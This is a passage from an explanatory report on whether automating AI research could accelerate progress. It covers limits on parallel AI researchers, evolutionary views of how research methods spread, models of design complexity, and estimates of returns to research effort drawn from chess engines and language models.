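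Both sides can be right, at different numbers of copies. Suppose the star researcher's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than the hires' ideas, but the ideas of any two copies have a correlation of 0.75, while the hires think independently. The best idea from ten copies then has an expected quality of about 1.8, compared with 1.5 for ten hires. With a hundred of each, the copies reach about 2.25 and the hires 2.5. The hires overtake the copies at about 27. (If the later hires were weaker, the copies would keep their lead for longer.)

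The argument is strongest against estimates of λ from human history, which may be low partly because fast-growing fields had to hire weaker researchers. Copying AI researchers removes that cause of diminishing returns, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that must happen one after another, and it makes the researchers' ideas overlap more.

Copied AI systems have advantages in coordination. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical weights and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks moving from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.75 to 0.25 would raise the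 best of 1,000 ideas from 1.62 to 2.81, about the same as the best idea from 240 independent researchers.

The two advantages conflict because copies that read the same logs avoid repeating work but are more likely to draw the same conclusions. *AReaL-RSI* warns that indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle on one approach too early. Even a very large increase in P leaves a finite limit, so if the number of AI researchers kept growing quickly, the increase would only delay the problem.

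### Adding agents to one problem

Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling by giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much investing in them changes that size.

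He warns that the design has to separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from the rising difficulty of the problem. A larger group gets further in a week and so faces harder problems, which means its results could flatten even if its agents cooperated perfectly. One solution would be to time how long each group takes to reach the same target. If λ is constant, ten times as many agents would cut the time by the same factor at every group size. If there is a ceiling, the time saved would shrink toward zero as groups approached it. METR's work on NanoGPT points to another risk, that agents may have seen later records for the same problem during training, which would make them look better than they are.

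Nobody seems to have published the experiment Trammell describes, but several studies come close. METR's NanoGPT runs varied how much money the agents spent, not the number of agents. *ENPIRE* (2026) varied the number, pairing each AI agent with a robot, and found that adding pairs greatly shortened the time it took to find a good way to train the robots. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four on four tasks. Four agents did better on three of the tasks, including a programming-contest problem where they scored 21% higher, but no better on the fourth, which involved training a small language model. On the contest problem, the four agents' best score rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Part of this slowdown probably has little to do with parallel work, since teams whose agents periodically discarded their earlier sessions did better on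 another task. The study also doesn't show how a thousand agents would perform, since it tested at most four.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that more agents help solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds those gains far below what forecasts of runaway AI progress assume. He extends the measured curves to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment, and acknowledges that there is less data than he would like.

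*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (Trammell 2026) suggests a second test that needs no new agents. Researchers could check whether each past improvement to NanoGPT works on its own or only in combination with others. Different people could have found independent improvements at the same time, but they probably had to find heavily dependent ones in sequence. METR (2026) has already sorted the records in NanoGPT's speed contest by how deep each idea was and whether contestants invented, adapted or imported it. The Muon optimizer, for example, set the third record and counts as invented. To learn whether later records depended on Muon, researchers would have to restore the old optimizer and measure which later gains survive.

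## The case for seeing AI research as an evolving population

People who hold the fourth view, the evolutionary one, also think it matters how strongly one improvement depends on another. They think research speeds up when methods become easier to alter without breaking them, and when others quickly copy the alterations that work. The idea is older than modern AI and comes from attempts to explain how people learn anything new.

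### Trying things without knowing what will work

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention", in which people and animals try things without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. He accepted that most learning is more efficient than blind trial and error. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains, he thought living things had gained shortcuts such as vision, which lets an animal find its way without bumping into things. But he argued that these shortcuts arose through blind variation and selection, and that they use the same process when they operate. In AI research, a trial on a small model is a similar shortcut, because an idea that fails there uses less compute than one that fails on a large model.

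In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) admits that he was wrong to treat "blind" and "random" as equivalent in earlier versions of the theory. He now scores how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how readily the idea occurs to someone, how useful it is, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Moonshot's decision to add weight decay to Muon would score fairly high, perhaps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.57, because weight decay was a known remedy for growing weights. An equally useful idea that someone reached only after long work and pursued on a hunch might score 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045. Blindness is a matter of degree on this definition, so the theory leaves room for research taste.

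Cziko's *Without Miracles*, a book about selection as a general theory of knowledge, argues that Campbell went too far if he meant that all successful adaptation happens by selection. One counterexample is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights accordingly instead of trying random changes. But Cziko adds that it can get stuck on a poor solution, and the usual remedy is to restart from different random weights. He also argues that any mechanism of this kind must itself have come from earlier variation and selection.

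### Hull's mechanism for science

The philosopher David Hull thought that saying science evolves meant little without an explanation of how. He proposed a mechanism in *Science as a Process* (1988) and summarised it in an article, *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988). He defined selection using two roles. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact, as a gene does. An interactor, such as an animal, deals as a whole with its environment, and its success or failure determines which replicators spread. In science, the replicators are ideas, methods and reports of data, and the interactors are mainly scientists, because someone has to test a method. If a method became common purely by chance, Hull would call that drift, not selection.

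On Hull's account, scientists want others to use and credit their work. Citing earlier research wins support for a new claim but makes it look less original. Scientists often accept findings that support their own work without testing them, and test only those that threaten it. The most severe tests therefore come from rivals, who have different assumptions and lose nothing if the claim is false. Hull concluded that science should change fastest when divided into competing groups. He points out that the French Academy once tried to have its members work in relative anonymity for the common good. The attempt failed, and by 1699 the Academy expected each member to make discoveries that also advanced his own standing.

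The history of Muon partly fits this account. Its proposers claimed large gains on small models, and other groups found the faults that appeared at scale. But the group at Moonshot was trying to use Muon rather than refute it, so competition for credit was not the only thing that exposed those faults.

Critics object that scientists try to solve problems, while genetic mutations have no aim. Hull replies that animal breeders also choose on purpose, and that Darwin's argument for natural selection began with breeding. He adds that nearly all scientists are trying to solve problems and few succeed, so the success rate would hardly differ if they weren't trying. That seems too strong, since the sugarcane breeders in Barbados needed about a seventh as many seedlings per success as before once they began crossing plants for desired traits. But the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did no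 better than chance at predicting which of two AI methods would win, which is closer to what Hull would expect.

### Conference papers as a population

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, apply this way of thinking to deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. They distinguish how a method works from why it exists. Caffeine, for example, keeps people awake because it resembles a chemical that acts on brain cells. Explaining why such an unlikely molecule exists also requires the history of the coffee plant, which evolved caffeine as a defence against insects whose brain chemistry is partly like ours.

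Kaznatcheev and Kording treat the papers and code from each year of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, as one generation of a population. They find three hallmarks of evolution:

- Variation: the algorithms in one year's papers differ in many traits, such as the number of layers.
- Heritability: papers take traits from papers of earlier years.
- Differential survival: some traits become more common over the years and others disappear.

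One example is the activation function, the rule that turns the input of an artificial neuron into its output. Many early papers used tanh, an S-shaped curve. Over time ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, became more common, and tanh began to disappear.

On this view, a successful algorithm draws on both its training data and the field's record of what worked and what didn't. That record matters because, averaged over every possible problem, no learning algorithm is better than any other (the no-free-lunch theorem). An algorithm can do well only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems people actually have. Kaznatcheev and Kording think deep learning acquired suitable assumptions as successive generations of researchers kept what worked.

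Selection of this kind is usually slow, but deep learning improved quickly. Kaznatcheev and Kording therefore looked to the supply of new variants to explain the speed.

### Deconstraints

Genes guide an animal's development rather than specifying each part, and the parts respond to one another as they develop. Human blood vessels, for example, grow where cells signal that they need oxygen, not according to a genetic map of every vessel. If a mutation makes a limb larger, the blood supply can therefore adjust without a second mutation.

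Kaznatcheev and Kording call such an arrangement a deconstraint, a change that lets one part adjust automatically when another changes, so that the whole keeps working. In deep learning, the description of an algorithm in a paper corresponds to the genes, and development is everything that turns that description into a trained model, including writing the code and running it.

A small example shows how much a deconstraint can help. Suppose a system has two parts with ten possible settings each, and each setting of one part works with only one setting of the other. If a researcher starts with a working pair and changes only one part, the system always breaks. Changing both parts at random works one time in nine, and with four parts that must all match, changing all of them works one time in 729. If the other parts adjusted themselves, every change to the first part would give a system that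 runs. Most of those systems would still be no better than the old one, but the researcher could at least test them.

Kaznatcheev and Kording give three main examples.

The first is backpropagation, which sets a neural network's weights from labelled examples. A researcher who changes the network's design can therefore train it again instead of working out by hand how every other part should change. A small change to a hand-written program that recognises faces can easily stop it from working. A neural network is less brittle because its behaviour depends on numerical weights, and a small change in a weight usually has a small effect.

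The second is hyperparameter optimization. Hyperparameters are settings that control training, such as the number of neurons or the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. The best values depend on the rest of the design, so a good new design can fail just because it kept the old learning rate. Researchers once had to find the values by hand, but now a program can search for them. This saves labour but not compute, since each setting tested needs some training. A laboratory with few spare chips would gain less from it.

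The third is automatic differentiation. Training a network requires the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. When Kording built networks in 2002, he wrote code for the loss, worked out the gradient with calculus, and wrote separate code for that. If the two pieces of code didn't match, the model usually failed. By 2022, Kaznatcheev could write only the code for the loss, and software calculated the gradient. Someone who doesn't know calculus can now try a new loss function in a few lines of code.

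They also list Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW inherited its separate step sizes, as a deconstraint. The K2 team's fix for runaway attention scores also fits the definition, because it works automatically and let the team keep both Muon and their chosen attention design at a much larger scale.

### How connections between parts slow the search

Kaznatcheev and Kording's account has no numbers, but an earlier model of technology shows how large the effect of such connections could be. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, describe a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. Let d be the number of components that change together. Each trial then has three steps:

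1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the d − 1 components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose that every component can cost anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and that each now costs 0.1. If d is 1, a trial succeeds when the new cost is below 0.1, which happens one time in 10. If d is 2, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens one time in 50. If d is 3, a trial succeeds about one time in 222. The gap widens as the technology improves. Once each component costs 0.01, the odds are one in 100 when d is 1, one in 5,000 when d is 2 and about one in 222,000 when d is 3.

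The total cost c after many trials, t, therefore follows a power law:

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

Here γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance of drawing a cost below some low value x is proportional to $x^{\gamma}$, so γ is 1 in the example above. The table applies McNerney and colleagues' approximate formula to a technology with ten components and a γ of 1.

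| Components that change together (d) | Cost after 10,000 trials, as a share of the original | After 100,000 trials | After 1,000,000 trials | Total trials needed to halve the cost again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 4.6% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 8 times as many |

A deconstraint would lower d. Suppose d is 3 for the first 100,000 trials, which bring the cost down to 2.1%. If nothing changes, another 100,000 trials bring it to 1.7%. If someone instead reduces d to 2 after the first 100,000 trials, the next 100,000 bring the cost to 0.6%. With d at 3, reaching that cost would have taken about 4.8 million trials in total. Progress speeds up sharply in this example, although the number of trials each year stays the same and the researchers are no better at choosing them.

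If software efficiency is the inverse of cost and each unit of research effort yields one trial, the model's returns to research effort, r, are 1/(γd). With one independent component, this reduces to the simplest search model, where γ is the exponent of the Pareto tail. When d components change together, β rises from γ to γd, so the search behaves as if good ideas were much rarer. Reducing d from 3 to 2 raises r by half, but r can't exceed 1/γ however much researchers simplify the design.

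When some components have more connections than others, the slowest-improving component eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. Researchers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. If the easiest routes to three components involve changing one, two and four components together, the technology's "design complexity" is 4, the largest of these numbers. In McNerney and colleagues' simulations, a technology with one bottleneck often made little progress for long periods and then improved suddenly by a large amount. Progress was steadier when several components were equally hard to improve. The number of components did not affect the exponent, so dividing a system into more parts helps only if the parts depend less on one another.

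The evidence for the model is indirect. In many industries, cost falls to about 80% of its former level each time cumulative production doubles, which is what the model predicts when γd is about 3. But other models can also produce power laws. McNerney and colleagues proposed a direct test, comparing maps of which components affect which others with the rates at which different technologies improved, but did not carry it out. The model also assumes that trials are random and that costs add up, whereas researchers choose their trials and efficiency gains in AI tend to multiply. The figures in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the actual speed of AI research, though connections between components should still slow it down for the same reason.

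### Why progress sped up, and why some methods survive

An acceleration that research effort can't account for would appear in the idea production function as a lower β or a better distribution of ideas, without identifying the cause. Kaznatcheev and Kording think that deconstraints made new methods easier to find and more valuable once found, and that this might be one reason deep learning has recently advanced so quickly.

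That hedge is appropriate. Neural networks trained with backpropagation could recognise handwritten digits by 1989 but not real-world objects until 2012, so backpropagation alone was not enough. Compute also grew enormously over those years, and Kaznatcheev and Kording don't try to separate its effect from that of deconstraints.

The evolutionary view may be more useful for explaining which methods survive. In Kortum's model, a new technique that doesn't beat the best existing one has no further effect, but in a population, a method can survive because it makes other methods easier to build. Researchers adopt automatic differentiation because it saves them work on their own papers, and this also lets the whole field try more loss functions. Benchmarks and the available chips also influence which methods spread.

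A method's value also depends on which other methods the field already has. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, using the same recipe collection as Fink and Teimouri. Cayenne appears in 7,950 of the recipes and cocoa in 4,801, so cayenne is more useful in a kitchen with all 381 ingredients. In a kitchen with a third of the ingredients, a cook could make about 86 of the cocoa recipes but only about 40 of the cayenne ones, because recipes with cayenne tend to need more ingredients. Fink and colleagues found even more of these reversals among the tools companies use to build software.

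An AI method that depends on many others can look useless for years and then become valuable. Training models to reason at length, for example, would have looked useless in a model the size of GPT-2. Hull noted that an idea can remain unused in a journal for generations until someone finds and uses it. A field that publishes its failures and odd results therefore keeps a stock of variants that it may need later.

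Kaznatcheev and Kording are unsure what exactly evolves. It could be papers, as in their main account, or scientists, who learn a set of methods when they are young and then mostly write similar papers for the rest of their careers. If it is scientists, new methods would spread partly through the arrival of new people, and more money for established researchers might mostly produce more papers like their earlier ones. Kaznatcheev and Kording suggest using the archive of NeurIPS papers to measure how traits spread. They would also like to study the papers the conference rejected, because the published record contains mainly the methods that survived.

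## How fast returns to research effort diminish: the estimates

If researchers have made AI methods easier to alter, as Kaznatcheev and Kording believe, past improvements should hinder new ones less than they used to. In the idea production function, that means a lower β and therefore a higher r, the returns to research effort. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown.

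### Two growth rates

When software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for long enough, the idea production function implies that

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of software efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Both are in natural logarithms, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by each input's share of research spending. These weights are right only if laboratories divide their money sensibly. If salaries take a third of the budget and staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, while compute takes the rest and grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use the same figure.

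Another way to measure effort is to adjust the growth in total research spending for prices. If spending grows 2.5-fold in a year while the average price of inputs falls by a sixth, effort has tripled. But AI research, in which computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not, has no ready-made price index.

The table gives r for several combinations of growth rates. The four factors in the first column are all published estimates of yearly software progress.

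| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year | r if effort grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 times | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 times | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.43 |

Research effort is hardest to measure when the mix of inputs changes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their estimate because nobody outside the company knows how much of the research budget that inference takes. If it averaged 5% of the budget while growing 100-fold, effort would have grown about 2.1-fold over the six months instead of 1.7-fold, and software progress of threefold a year would imply an r of 0.73 instead of 1.

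### The threshold at 1

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* spells out the strong assumptions behind the earlier result that progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. That result assumes that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort equals the efficiency of the AI systems multiplied by the number of chips.

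The threshold therefore doesn't apply directly to a laboratory where people still do much of the work. An r of 1.5 in such a laboratory means only that software has improved faster than effort has grown.

To run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, a laboratory has to halve the compute needed to run each one. Most estimates measure other kinds of efficiency, such as how much compute training takes. Muon roughly halves the compute needed to train a model, but that doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the model. Epoch AI also warns that the simple condition overstates the case for acceleration if progress needs experiments as well as thinking, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources those experiments need.

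Finally, any use of historical estimates assumes that AI researchers will relate to the existing stock of ideas as human researchers have. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly make this assumption so that they can use the record of human research to predict the effects of AI research.

### A chess engine with good records

The most careful estimate of r for software comes from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared several ways of estimating r and applied them to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers measure how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They have also measured how much extra computing time raises the rating, which let Erdil and colleagues convert Elo gains into efficiency gains, with 100 points worth about a doubling of computing speed.

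They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers completed each day on the program's shared testing platform. This is close to counting draws in a search model, because each test scores a proposed change. They had about 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year over the period and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the idea production function, with random noise that allowed for occasional large jumps. They allowed for jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted r was 0.825, about a third of the simple ratio. Its standard error was 0.15, so an r of 1 is within the margin of error.

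The two results differ because Stockfish was not on a steady growth path. With an r of 0.825, tests that grow by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so on the fitted model the actual 55% was temporary. Calculating r for AI by dividing two growth rates risks the same error, since a few years of unusually fast progress would make r look higher than it is.

The fit also gave a λ of 0.39, so doubling the number of daily tests would speed up progress by only about 31%. In the simplest search model, where the draws are independent, λ is 1 and doubling the tests would double the speed. The estimate for Stockfish may be lower because its developers were testing many similar changes at once.

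Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that the number of tests affected progress (p = 0.004), but they consider it weaker than they would like. Volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly because it then seems worth working on, so progress could be partly driving effort. The researchers looked for an outside influence on testing that would separate this effect from the effect of testing on progress, but did not find one.

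Erdil and colleagues had less success with the whole American economy, where they used Bloom and colleagues' figures on productivity and researcher numbers from 1948 to 2014. Their estimate of r was about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (with a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They conclude that any belief that researchers drove American productivity growth must rest on other grounds.

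AI data have the same weakness because staff, compute and software efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially. Researchers can estimate the ratio r from this history, but they can learn little about λ or β separately.

### Estimates for AI research

Few fields keep records as good as Stockfish's. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years.

| Field | What became more efficient | Period | Efficiency doubled every |
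|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training compute | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed | 2015–2019 | 11 months |
| Programs that check whether a logical formula can be true | Running time | 1997–2018 | 2 years |
| Programs that find the best plan under fixed constraints | Running time | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years |

Some of these rates are rough. For the logic programs, Erdil and colleagues took a published finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the two-year doubling of Moore's Law. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published on each subject.

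They had one observation per field, so they used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of plausible values for λ and β and giving more weight to those that would have produced the observed progress. Their median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but they couldn't rule out a value below 1 in any of them. A single observation also can't show whether the model fits, so Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight.

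Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models in 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers, which is a poor measure of work that companies don't publish.

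They therefore also tried figures for a single company, OpenAI. After late 2022, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency of AI workers came from a similar ratio, but he counted only labour as research effort.

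Ho and Whitfill also calculated what would happen if AI systems multiplied labour while compute stayed fixed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and keeps that share as labour grows, a 1% rise in labour raises effort by only a third of a percent. That cuts the effective r to a third of its value, so even their highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. The calculation greatly understates the uncertainty about how well labour can replace compute, but it shows that an r of 1.9 is not enough on its own to predict a runaway acceleration.

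Chan and colleagues find the range of 1.2 to 1.9 more striking. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. That time depends heavily on r, λ and the starting speed. If λ is 1 and efficiency initially triples each year, the tenfold speedup takes about 1.7 years if r is 1.9 and about 4.9 years if r is 1.2.

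### How fast software improves

Many of these estimates assume that software for language models improves about threefold a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought have pointed out that this figure is probably too low, and Ho, who helped produce it, now agrees. In an essay for Epoch AI, he puts the rate at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

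Ho writes that the correction should raise estimates of r several-fold. The ratio formula gives an increase of about 2.1-fold, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. This would raise the estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to 2.0. The correction may not apply to the whole period, because Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently. Faster progress over a short period would also push the ratio above the true r, as in chess.

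His 80% range for software progress, from 2 to 50 times a year, barely constrains r. If effort triples each year, the low end gives an r of 0.63 and the high end gives 3.6.

The range is so wide because researchers have to infer software progress from the models that companies happened to release. One method is to choose a level of capability and compare how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. Ho gives an example of how misleading the results can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to about 244-million-fold in a year.

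The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to training compute and release date. Ho and colleagues used both methods in the 2024 paper behind the threefold figure. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated about threefold a year. In a later paper, Ho and co-authors estimated sixfold with their main method and 20-fold with another, and Aaron Scher's best guess was 20-fold. The 2024 paper's range runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, and Scher's from 2 to 200.

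Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found another problem with the 2024 paper. The data don't show how good each company's software was, which may affect how much compute the company chooses to use. If companies with better software train smaller models because those are enough to reach their goals, compute will look less useful than it is, and the statistical model will attribute too much of the improvement over time to software. If companies with better software train larger models instead, the error goes the other way. Ho says that progress could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated. At that rate, growth would be about 13% a year instead of a tripling, and r would be about 0.1 instead of 1.

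Ho still finds a rate of several times a year plausible, because different methods agree that progress was fast and a simple comparison of two OpenAI models implies gains of 2 to 5 times a year. The small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge.

### Is AI research near the threshold now?

Full automation is still some way off, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems already help research enough to sustain an acceleration. In their model, better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems raise research effort, and more effort produces better software. With compute and staff held fixed, progress accelerates if the product of the three effects is above 1:

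$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional unit of capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the gain in capability from better software. If AI systems did all the research and effort rose in proportion to software efficiency, the last two terms would multiply to 1, and the condition would simplify to $r > 1$.

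They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better software helps as much as an equal increase in compute, and they set r at 1.

A 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency on a fixed stock of chips adds 6.5 points to the index. If r is 1, research effort also has to rise 2.7-fold for software to keep growing at the same rate. Spread over 6.5 points, that is about 15% per point (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this calibration Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

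They then estimate the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16), below the 15% needed.

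Both figures could change substantially. The 15% threshold depends on r. If software progress is tenfold a year and effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If software progress is only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%. The threshold would also change if better software and more compute don't raise capability equally, which depends partly on whether improvements are scale-dependent.

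The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4% per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up every part of research. If labour is a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

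However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If research had become 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive by the end of the last six, each of those six points would have been worth about 16%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

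Their paper describes another way to estimate the gain, which makes the threshold look harder to reach. More capable AI researchers can make up for having fewer of them, and an older comparison of training and inference suggests that one point on the index is worth 15 to 30% more inference compute. The rise in research effort per point is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. To reach 15%, inference would have to take about half of all research spending if a point is worth 30% more compute, and all of it if a point is worth 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the comparison out of date, since it combines separate studies of different tasks and models. It also leaves out any gain from AI systems that can do research tasks their predecessors could not do at all.

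### What the counts leave out

Researchers who use the ratio formula attribute all measured progress to the inputs they count as effort. Their estimate of r is too high if they leave out an input that grew faster than the rest, and too low if the omitted input grew more slowly.

Research outside a laboratory is the hardest to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but couldn't, because so many kinds of research contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. Language models also draw on other fields. For example, their residual connections, which let a network pass information around a layer unchanged, came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic work would probably raise r, because academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of companies. Suppose that half of the effective effort comes from outside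 and grows 1.5-fold a year, while the company's own effort triples. Total effort then grows about 2.1-fold, and software progress of threefold a year implies an r of about 1.5, compared with 1 if only the company's effort is counted.

Growth in spending can also overstate growth in effort. When a field already employs many good researchers, a company that doubles its budget may have to pay more for each one or hire weaker ones. Effort then less than doubles, and r is again higher than the estimate.

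Data may matter more than either. Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho summarises, thinks most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Companies have moved from unfiltered web text to carefully selected and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

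Ho finds this persuasive because the algorithms alone don't seem to have changed enough. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and if software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model's software would be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two have fairly similar designs. He isn't sure that data explains the rest of the progress, since some studies tried to exclude imitation and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

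If Millidge is right, the denominator of r should count spending on data as research effort, and if that spending has grown faster than the rest of the budget, current estimates of r are too high. Future progress would then depend on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining text gives a one-time gain, whereas AI systems could help produce training tasks for later stages of training. A laboratory that automated that work might keep improving quickly with few new algorithms.

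Imitation creates another problem, because estimates normally count only the small model's compute, not the compute that trained the larger model it imitates. An r based on gains from imitation would be too high for predicting acceleration at the frontier.

The last omission is the growth of training compute, which has increased by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Ho objects that existing models of acceleration treat software progress as the product of research effort, even though some of it may have come from using a few old innovations at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. If training compute stopped growing and only the smaller gain remained, r would be 0.37. Epoch AI raises a related worry about hardware, which has historically improved at a similar rate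 to software, perhaps because better chips let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose that benefit.

### Which data would settle r

A few companies hold most of the missing numbers. The most valuable is the rate of software progress, because it accounts for so much of the range in r. Outsiders have little reliable information on the training compute of models released since 2024, and even less on how much of it goes to later training stages. A laboratory could measure its own progress better than outsiders can by training models with an old recipe and a current one at several scales. If it also swapped the two recipes' datasets, it would learn how much of the gain came from data.

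To measure research effort, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference for AI systems that do research, and how each has grown. They also want staff numbers broken down by role and seniority, since a headcount that includes sales staff is a poor measure of research effort. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports of these figures, because companies now release them voluntarily and unevenly.

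Even perfect growth figures would give only r, not λ and β separately. To separate them, a company would have to deliberately vary its inputs, for example by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest instead asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer for both gives λ. If doubling both made research 1.4 times as fast, λ would be about 0.5, and if r were 1, β would also be about 0.5. These answers would be opinions, but from people who decide every week how to divide chips and staff.

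## Whether better research can replace compute: the evidence

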